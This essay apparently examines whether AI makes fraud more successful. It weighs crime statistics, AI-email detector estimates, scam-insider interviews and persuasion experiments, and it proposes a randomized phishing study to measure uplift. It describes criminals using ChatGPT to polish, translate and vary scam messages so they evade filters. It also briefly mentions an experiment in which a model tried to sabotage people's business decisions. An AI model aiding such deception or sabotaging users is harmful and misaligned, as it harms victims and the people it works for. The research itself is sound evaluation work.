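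City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* attributes the rise in losses to AI, citing UK Finance. In FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*, Ruth Ray of UK Finance says AI makes fraud easier because criminals can polish their messages and build websites quickly. She is well placed to hear what banks are seeing, but UK Finance's statistics cannot be used to test the claim.

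### Why losses rise

Reported losses are a product of four quantities:

reported losses = N × p × L × r

Reported losses depend on how many people criminals approach, what share of them lose money, how much they lose on average and what share of losses victims report. Only the share of people who lose money measures how often the deception works. A 26% rise in reported losses could come entirely from criminals approaching 26% more people.

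In the UK, the number of cases rose by 7%, from 231,474 to 248,070, while the average loss per case rose by 11%, from about £2,090 to £2,320. More than half of the increase in total losses therefore came from larger losses per case.

BioCatch, a fraud detection company that co-wrote a foreword to the UK Finance report, recorded 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine UK financial institutions. If attempts grew that fast across the industry, the share that succeeded fell by about a third (1.07 / 1.62 = 0.66). This rough estimate does not show that people became harder to fool, because banks may have stopped more payments, BioCatch may have become better at spotting attempts, and nine institutions are not the whole industry. But it hardly supports the foreword's claim that AI has boosted criminals' success.

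Comparing types of scam doesn't make AI's effect any clearer. Losses to chief executive fraud, invoice fraud and impersonation fell to record lows, even though fluent emails and cloned voices should be especially useful for these scams. Losses to investment, romance and purchase scams reached record highs. UK Finance credits the falls to prevention by banks and better-informed customers. If banks' defences improved more against some scams than others, this pattern could have appeared even if AI helped criminals with all of them.

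Email accounted for only 1% of these UK cases and 7% of the losses, while 66% of cases began online, for instance on social media or marketplaces. Most experiments on AI deception have used email. (Phishing that steals a password leads to unauthorised fraud, which UK Finance counts separately.)

Reporting habits change too. Since October 2024, UK rules have required payment firms to reimburse many victims of this kind of fraud, which gives people more reason to report it. In the FBI's figures, people aged 60 or over filed 1% of phishing complaints in 2023 and 25% in 2025, while the total number of phishing complaints fell by a third. This probably reflects a change in how people fill in the form, or in how the FBI sorts complaints, rather than such a large change in criminals' targets in two years. Reported phishing losses rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million over the same period, but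 this doesn't show that phishing became eleven times as effective.

Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking a sample of the public directly. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, estimates that people in England and Wales experienced 4.5 million incidents of fraud in the year to June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier. The rise came from bank and credit account fraud, where a thief may use stolen card details without deceiving the cardholder. The ONS also reports that only about 3 million of the 4.2 million incidents in the year to March 2025 involved a financial loss. As with police reports, victims can't tell an interviewer what software the criminal used.

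### How much malicious email AI writes

Researchers have instead tried to identify AI use from the text of the messages. The main academic estimate comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between two American universities and Barracuda Networks. The researchers ran three detectors of AI-written text on hundreds of thousands of unwanted or malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. By the end of that period, their most precise detector attributed at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise to AI.

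A classifier is the measuring instrument here, and it makes the same two kinds of error as a phishing filter. If π is the true share of AI-written emails, s the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of human-written emails that it flags by mistake, the apparent share is

q = sπ + f(1 − π)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones. On 10,000 emails, this invented detector would give:

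| True AI share | AI emails flagged | Human emails flagged | Apparent AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 18% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 50% |

If AI wrote 10% of the emails, the detector reports nearly twice that share, and people wrote half of the emails it flags. At a true share of 50%, false positives and false negatives cancel out. False positives therefore distort the estimate most when AI use is still rare, so a figure like 14% is less reliable than one like 51%.

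Researchers who know both error rates can correct for them:

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the middle row this gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10, the true share. If they wrongly believed that f was 5%, they would get 15%.

Hao and colleagues measured the false positive rate, f, on criminals' emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Those emails were almost certainly written without a language model, so any that a detector flags is a false positive. All three detectors found a steady rise after the release, which would be unlikely if AI use had not grown. A security company's estimate without a measured false positive rate can't be corrected in this way, so it is at best a reason to investigate further.

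The method assumes that the emails people write in 2025 resemble those they wrote in 2022. If human spammers have since moved to smoother templates, f has risen and the estimate is too high. Newer models may also be harder to detect, which would make the estimate too low. Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* quotes a warning that reliable detection may become impossible as models write more like people. The study also covered only emails that Barracuda had caught. If AI-written messages get past filters more easily, they make up a larger share of the malicious email that reaches inboxes than of the email in the study.

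It is also unclear how much of the deception in a flagged email comes from AI. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (Barracuda, 2025) reports that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the human-written ones, but conveyed no more urgency. In *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), Hao's interpretation is that attackers use AI to improve the writing and have not changed their strategies. A detector may well flag an email as AI-written when a criminal planned and drafted it and a model only corrected it.

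Some spam emails also looked like reworded versions of one another. Barracuda thinks attackers may be testing which wording gets past defences and draws more clicks. Wang presents such testing as a finding, not a possibility. But spammers could also vary the text only to avoid filters, which can look for repeated messages, so we can't determine a sender's motive from an email's text. Hao told TechRepublic, for *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that attackers mainly use AI to evade spam filters and remove errors.

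The share of emails written by AI also doesn't measure how often they succeed. Detectors attribute 14% of business email compromise messages to AI, but only 0.5% of complaints to the FBI about this fraud mention it, probably because victims did not know that AI had written the email. If the complaints did record every use of AI, the two figures would mean that an AI-written email was about thirty times less likely to lead to a complaint than a human-written one.

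### What insiders say

People who run scams know which tools they use. Between 2022 and 2025, alongside the seven-day experiment, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

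The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported daily use of ChatGPT. Thirty of them mentioned reaching it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Managers had told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

The work was mostly copying and pasting. Workers had ChatGPT rewrite their drafts in a given style, such as an "upper-class professional", translate messages into languages like Arabic or Portuguese, and draft replies to victims' messages. At least three-quarters of the 34 workers reported these uses. Fewer than 35% described steps towards automation, such as machine-written opening messages or one worker using AI to answer several victims at once.

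Nobody described a model that ran the weeks of trust-building on its own, let alone a whole scam. Insiders named cost as the main barrier, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model's output. Gressel and colleagues consider full automation inevitable as prices fall, but this is a forecast based on a cost comparison from 2024 and 2025. They also estimate that 87% of scam labour is conversation that a model could take over, but the figure comes from the staffing of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar.

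The 34 interviewees were not a random sample of scam workers, because the researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts. A random sample would have given a 95% interval of about 90% to 100% for the share of scam workers using ChatGPT. Several interviewees may also have worked in the same compound, although the team identified more than 500 suspected sites. Even so, it would be surprising for all 34 to report using ChatGPT if few scam workers did.

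The interviews are good evidence that criminals use language models, but they can't establish whether the models make deception more effective. One AI specialist said that language models save time and make the scripts "more convincing". He could see the time savings himself, but nothing suggests that the syndicate compared scripts written with and without AI to find out which convinced more people.

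Translation can help criminals and still leave this question open. A worker who cannot write Portuguese needs a translator to deceive Portuguese speakers, so ChatGPT lets the compound approach people it could not reach before. This uplift comes from a higher N in the formula above, and a native speaker's messages might still work better.

The division of labour is weak evidence in the other direction. Once a victim trusts the scammer, senior staff take over to extract the money, and insiders considered this stage too important to automate. The managers evidently did not expect a model to outperform their best people, though they may have been wrong or may never have tried it.

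### Cases that AI companies find

Unlike victims and banks, AI companies can see what a criminal asked the model to do. Their threat reports describe accounts they have caught and usually shut down. Mai and colleagues cite reports of criminals using AI to get remote jobs under false identities, profile victims and write phishing campaigns. They also complain that incident reports rarely say which model the criminal used or how existing defences performed.

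Microsoft, which also sells AI products, published one such case in September 2025. According to Sublime Security, Microsoft detected a phishing campaign against American organisations that hid malicious code inside image files. Microsoft's AI tool examined the code and found signs that a language model had written it, such as over-elaborate structure and unusually descriptive names. Here too, the evidence of AI use was an automated tool's assessment. The language model's known contribution was to hide code from security software, not to persuade recipients.

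A documented case proves that a kind of misuse happens, but even a hundred cases would not show how common it is, because of how companies find and publish them. A company sees only its own customers, so it misses criminals who run open models on their own computers, as the researchers at Braunschweig did. It is also more likely to notice users who stand out. Someone who asks for help stealing passwords may trigger an alert, while a scam worker who asks for a warmer Spanish translation looks like millions of other users. If the interviews are right about what scam workers mostly do, the most common misuse is also among the hardest to detect. The company then chooses which cases to publish, and it presumably prefers the striking ones.

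The number of published cases of misuse can rise because a company has hired more investigators, even if misuse has not changed. A provider also usually cannot see what happens in a scam after the text leaves its system. It can count the love letters a scammer generated, but it would need the victim's replies and bank records to know whether they worked.

### What better crime data could show

Abrupt changes in criminals' access to AI would help to estimate its effect, if someone recorded when they happened. Suppose a provider cut off a group of scam compounds that relied on its model for Portuguese but had native speakers for Chinese. If the number of Portuguese-speaking victims fell from 100 a month to 70, while the number of Chinese-speaking victims fell from 100 to 95, the extra drop of 25 would be a reasonable estimate of how many victims a month the model had added. The release of ChatGPT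 is much less useful because nearly everyone got access at once, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

Police could use seized devices to record whether a scammer used AI, which would be better evidence than the victim's guess. In one national operation, officers from a specialist UK fraud unit helped seize 50 devices, according to UK Finance. A scammer's phone or laptop may hold both the chats with victims and the requests to a model, so investigators could record what AI did in each case. Comparing chats written with and without AI would still require care, because a scammer may reserve the extra effort of using AI for the most promising targets.

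The most useful addition would be a count of the people criminals approached. UK Finance counts only cases in which someone lost money, so its figures can't be used to calculate how often approaches succeed. Phone networks and online platforms see many of the approaches, and banks see the payments. UK mobile networks already send banks live signals about possible scams. If the networks and banks also matched their records afterwards, they could calculate victims and losses per thousand contacts, as the researchers who infiltrated the Storm network did for visits and purchases. A rise in that rate would at least mean that criminals were not merely sending more messages. To attribute the rise to AI, investigators would also need to know which contacts had involved AI.

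## What would count as evidence that AI makes deception more successful

Crime records cannot show how well the same criminals would have done without AI. That difference is the uplift, and its size depends on who the attacker is, whom they target, what counts as success, and how much time and money they have:

uplift = E[Y | attacker, targets, budget, with AI] − E[Y | attacker, targets, budget, without AI]

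Y is the outcome, such as the number of people who enter a password, and E means its average over many attacks. Everything except the AI has to be the same in both conditions. Researchers also have to specify which AI they mean and whether its safeguards are on.

Organisations use the word "uplift" in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Security Institute asks how malicious users could do real harm with it. OpenAI has used the term for the improvement of one model over an earlier one, which a company could report without testing any people.

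### What to hold fixed

In the Braunschweig experiment, the researcher who wrote by hand got more clicks per email, but the AI got more clicks per hour. The researcher got 24 clicks from 100 emails, and the AI got 330 from 3,310. The researcher needed seven minutes per email and the AI about 45 seconds, so the researcher got about two clicks an hour and the AI about eight.

| What stays fixed | Researcher | AI |
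|---|---|---|
| 100 recipients | 24 clicks | 10 clicks |
| 700 minutes of work or computing | 24 clicks | About 93 clicks |
| A 95% chance of at least one click | 11 emails, 77 minutes | 29 emails, 22 minutes |

The last row matters to a criminal who needs only one way into a network. If each email has an independent chance p of a click, the criminal must send ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) emails to have a 95% chance of at least one click.

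The researcher spent about 29 minutes per click. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of searching and computing at about $120 for 4,010 emails, or $0.30 per click for those they sent. Their introduction gives $150 for 3,310 emails, which would make it $0.45. A human writer working at the researcher's pace would have to earn about 60 cents an hour to match $0.30 per click.

This comparison leaves out the work of building the system, which included choosing the models, training one of them and inventing the senders. At 29 minutes per click, the researcher would have needed about 160 hours to get 330 clicks by hand. The AI saves labour on a campaign of this size only if the setup takes less time than that, though a criminal could reuse the system on another employer. The 29-minute figure is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the researcher's click rate corresponds to a range of about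 21 to 41 minutes.

The calculation also holds only if the attacker has enough targets. Someone who wants the finance director's password can't make up for a low click rate by writing to 900 other people. A bigger campaign is also more likely to be reported to the security team.

None of these figures quite measures the uplift, because they compare a person with a machine rather than the same attacker with and without the machine. A sensible attacker who had both options would use the machine for most targets and write to the most valuable ones by hand.

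### Cheaper conversation

Holding the message fixed can also hide a change in strategy. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains why some fraudsters tell stories that almost nobody believes. Sending an email costs next to nothing, but everyone who replies takes up the fraudster's time, and most never pay. An absurd story deters sceptics from replying, so the fraudster can spend that time on the people most likely to pay.

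In an invented example, a fraudster sends 100,000 emails and takes $1,000 from each victim. The profit is $1,000 per victim, minus the cost of a conversation for each reply.

| | Plausible story | Absurd story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 60 |
| Victims | 10 | 6 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $20 | −$10,000 | $4,800 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $0.50 | $9,500 | $5,970 |

When human labour costs $20 per conversation, only the absurd story makes a profit. Once a conversation costs less than about $4.26, the plausible story earns more, and a fraudster who switches to it gets ten victims instead of six, even though nobody has become easier to fool. An experiment that used the same story with and without AI would show no uplift here, while one that counted replies would show a 17-fold increase.

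In Herley's model, a tenfold drop in the share of people worth attacking can cut the number of victims found by a factor of 1,000, because the fraudster has to be so selective that he misses most of the people worth attacking. Cheaper conversations should increase the number of victims found, because the fraudster can afford to pursue people who probably won't pay.

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, predicted this soon after ChatGPT's release. They argued that the labour of persuading people limits scams more than the number of replies does, and that one scammer with a laptop could now hold hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed up to 2025 described nothing on that scale, but they did describe the screening we would expect from Herley's argument. Workers had to find out a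 target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue.

If AI made it worthwhile for scammers to keep talking to people they now drop, the number of victims could rise while the success rate per conversation fell. A study therefore has to report both.

### Lessons from experiments on real behaviour

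In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. In the first three, the persuader argued for a position on a UK policy issue. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI moved people 8.2 points further than randomly chosen online workers did, 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. A beginner therefore gains nearly twice as much as an expert by handing the task over to AI, at least when arguing about policy.

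In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1).

This is much stronger evidence about behaviour than a survey answer or a click. The human fundraisers also had a fair chance, since they earned £140 an hour and the best could win up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for differences between individual persuaders in their analysis, so the result is some evidence about similar fundraisers, not only the 18 who took part. However, they tested only one AI model, with one set of instructions based on a strategy that had worked in an earlier study.

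In one of the policy experiments, the researchers made some of the AI's replies about as short and slow as a debater's, at around 55 words and 92 seconds. Its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from delivering more information in the same conversation. A single phishing email gives it no such opportunity, so the result does not apply to email. The result is more relevant to chat scams, but the experiment disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Scam workers paste from prepared scripts, so the AI's speed would probably give it a smaller advantage over them.

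About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers still had a detectable effect on how much they donated. A short-lived effect is enough for a fraudster who needs one bank transfer, but not for a romance scammer who needs the victim to keep sending money.

Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) simulated a fraud more realistically, though without AI, in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*. They tested 644 people in the Chicago area, average age 86, who were already part of a long-term study of ageing. A review board allowed the researchers to deceive participants without asking for additional consent. Posing as the invented "US Retirement Protection Task Force", the researchers used letters, emails and a live caller to warn of suspicious activity on the person's file.

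Yu and colleagues tried to reach 644 people, and 203 answered the phone or called in. They classified 106 people as "converted", which is 16% of the 644 but 52% of the 203. Conversion included people who only raised no doubts. About 12% of the 644 gave away personal information, and close to 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

The study shows that researchers can test vulnerable people's behaviour, not just their opinions. The participants included 82 people with dementia, although 91 of the 106 who converted did not have it. The researchers could also compare those who converted with those who did not, because the long-term study had already measured memory, financial knowledge and awareness of scams.

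To measure how much AI helps, researchers could repeat the experiment with people randomly assigned to one of three kinds of caller: a person alone, a person reading suggestions from a language model, or a synthetic voice. In the original experiment, the deception worked on about half of the people who answered. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 385 answered calls for each kind of caller, which means calling about 1,300 people for each if the answer rate stays the same.

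### Persuasion and deception

Persuasion changes what someone believes or does, whether or not the persuader is honest, while deception gives them a false belief. The donation experiment mostly measured persuasion, because Save the Children is a real charity that could use the money.

However, some of the persuaders' claims were false, and the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with people's feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with changes of opinion. But the falsehoods were not randomly assigned, so this does not establish that lying works as well as telling the truth.

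In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. When participants never learned which answers were correct, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right did so 38% of the time. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the wrong adviser persuaded them 21% of the time and the right one 67%. The questions were difficult, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right with two options to choose from, so participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

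Fraud victims usually get no such feedback until their money is gone, and investment scammers even fake it. Gressel and colleagues describe fraudulent trading platforms that show victims early gains and often let them withdraw some real money.

In phishing, the crucial false belief is usually about who sent the message. Researchers studying deception should therefore ask participants, before debriefing them, who they thought the sender was.

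Having the same writers produce some honest messages for genuine senders would also help. If AI increased responses to honest and fraudulent messages equally, it would have made the writing more appealing rather than the false identity more believable, though a criminal would benefit from either effect.

### A study that could measure uplift

Researchers in other fields already measure AI's effect by comparing people who have it with people who don't. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten people without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. One person in the internet group and three in the AI group completed the task on the first attempt. With so few people, a difference that large could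 easily be due to chance (p is about 0.5).

The paper's advice on design is more useful than its result. Researchers should first describe the criminal they have in mind, including the criminal's skills and resources. The task should be hard enough that most people fail without AI, which leaves room for improvement. It should also have separate stages, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next.

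Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue against relying on significance tests, because people vary too much and studies will be too small. This argument is reasonable for laboratory work that takes each participant several days, but less convincing for phishing, where one campaign can reach thousands of people and clicks are easy to record.

A phishing study along these lines could work as follows:

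1. Recruit novices and people who run phishing tests for a living. Within each group, randomly give half of them access to a language model. Everyone may search the web.
2. Give all of them the same verified facts about their targets, the same lures and senders to choose from, and the same four hours. Record how many messages each person finishes.
3. Use one fixed version of the model, and supervise the people without access to it. If one in five of them secretly used AI, a true effect of 2 percentage points would look like 1.6.
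4. Randomly assign employees at a willing organisation to the attackers, and send each employee only one message.
5. Send copies through live spam filters to the researchers' own mailboxes. Let the messages to employees bypass the filter, so that delivery and human response are separate measurements.
6. Record clicks and reports, and whether people complete a form that does not store what they type. Then ask who they thought had written to them.
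7. Register the plan in advance, with one main outcome and the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

The analysis should keep everyone in the group they started in, even if the model refused to help or the person ignored it. Refusals are part of what a criminal gets from access to a model. An uncensored model would need its own group.

Researchers should combine delivery and response for each message before averaging across messages. Suppose half the messages always get through and persuade 2% of readers, while the other half never get through but would persuade 10%. Multiplying the averages (50% and 6%) gives a success rate of 3%, but the true rate is 1%.

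The difference in responses per message with and without AI shows whether AI makes each attempt more deceptive. Multiplying each response rate by the number of messages written in four hours, then comparing the totals, shows how much more an attacker achieves with AI in a working session.

### How many recipients and how many authors

Suppose 4% of people respond to messages written without AI and 6% to those written with it. The number of recipients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is

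n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94] / (0.06 − 0.04)² ≈ 1,900

The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, which would raise n to about 3,200. They accept a looser threshold for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

This formula treats every response as independent, which is wrong if a few people wrote all the messages. To generalise to other attackers, the study needs a sample of attackers too. If authors' true response rates vary with a standard deviation τ, and each group has k authors and n recipients, the variance of the measured difference is

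2τ²/k + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n

More recipients shrink only the second term. The table assumes that τ is 2 percentage points.

| Authors per group | Recipients per author | Recipients per group | Chance of detecting 4% against 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 475 | 1,900 | 24% |
| 4 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 29% |
| 19 | 100 | 1,900 | 55% |
| 78 | 30 | 2,340 | 80% |

With four authors per group, the study would probably miss the effect even with 20,000 recipients per group. The true value of τ is unknown and could be smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders of the same kind differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points on their attitude scale.

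Separate estimates for novices and experts would take four groups of 78, or 312 authors and about 9,400 recipients. That is large but not unrealistic, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 295 human persuaders and the Braunschweig experiment had 7,741 recipients. Fewer people would be needed if each author wrote some messages with AI and some without, because this would cancel out differences in talent. But authors who have seen the model's messages may start to imitate them when writing without AI.

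### How to word a finding

Most evidence will continue to come from simpler studies, which can support narrower claims.

| Evidence | A claim it can support | A claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Grades for a model's answers | The model gave ready-to-use text in response to a certain share of these requests | The model gives criminals little uplift |
| Filter test | These filters missed more of the AI-written messages | AI-written phishing deceives more people |
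| Simulated victim | These tactics worked on a model playing a victim | People would fall for them |
| Disclosed test | People found one version more believable than another | This share of employees would click |
| Covert test without a comparison arm | This share of the group clicked on AI-written phishing | AI raised the click rate |
| Covert comparison with one human author | The AI's messages did better or worse than this person's | AI is better or worse than human fraudsters |
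| Crime records | Reported losses rose, or investigators found AI in use | AI caused the rise |

The *Principles and Guidelines* offer a template for stating a result: the population and task, the kind of AI access, the effect size with its interval, the outcome, what the AI was compared with and the period, followed by a note that wider claims need more evidence. The like-for-like comparison at Braunschweig might be reported this way: "Among employees of one German university with public information online, AI-personalised emails raised the click rate by 4.5 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 6.8) compared with two generic emails, during a two-week campaign after a general warning. Other workplaces, lures and models need separate tests." This is much less quotable than "almost triples", but a regulator could act on it without misunderstanding what the researchers tested.

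A developer that finds no significant effect should also state the largest increase that the data do not rule out. If it tests 300 people per group and gets 12 clicks without its model and 15 with it, the difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.3 to 4.3. "We found no significant uplift" would be accurate, but the model could still have doubled the click rate.

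Developers have tested their models' influence on people since at least 2024. Jones and colleagues cite two such experiments. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had models try to persuade people to donate to charity, and Benton and colleagues at Anthropic had a model try to sabotage people's business decisions. Both tasks bear on deception, but the results don't show how much more a fraudster would achieve with a model than without one.

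To study fraud, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute graded models' answers. To study persuasion, the institute supported experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues on thousands of people. Readers of a developer's safety report should check which of these methods supports a claim about fraud. If people took part, the developer should also report who the human attackers were, what they could use instead of the model, and whether the model's safeguards were switched on.
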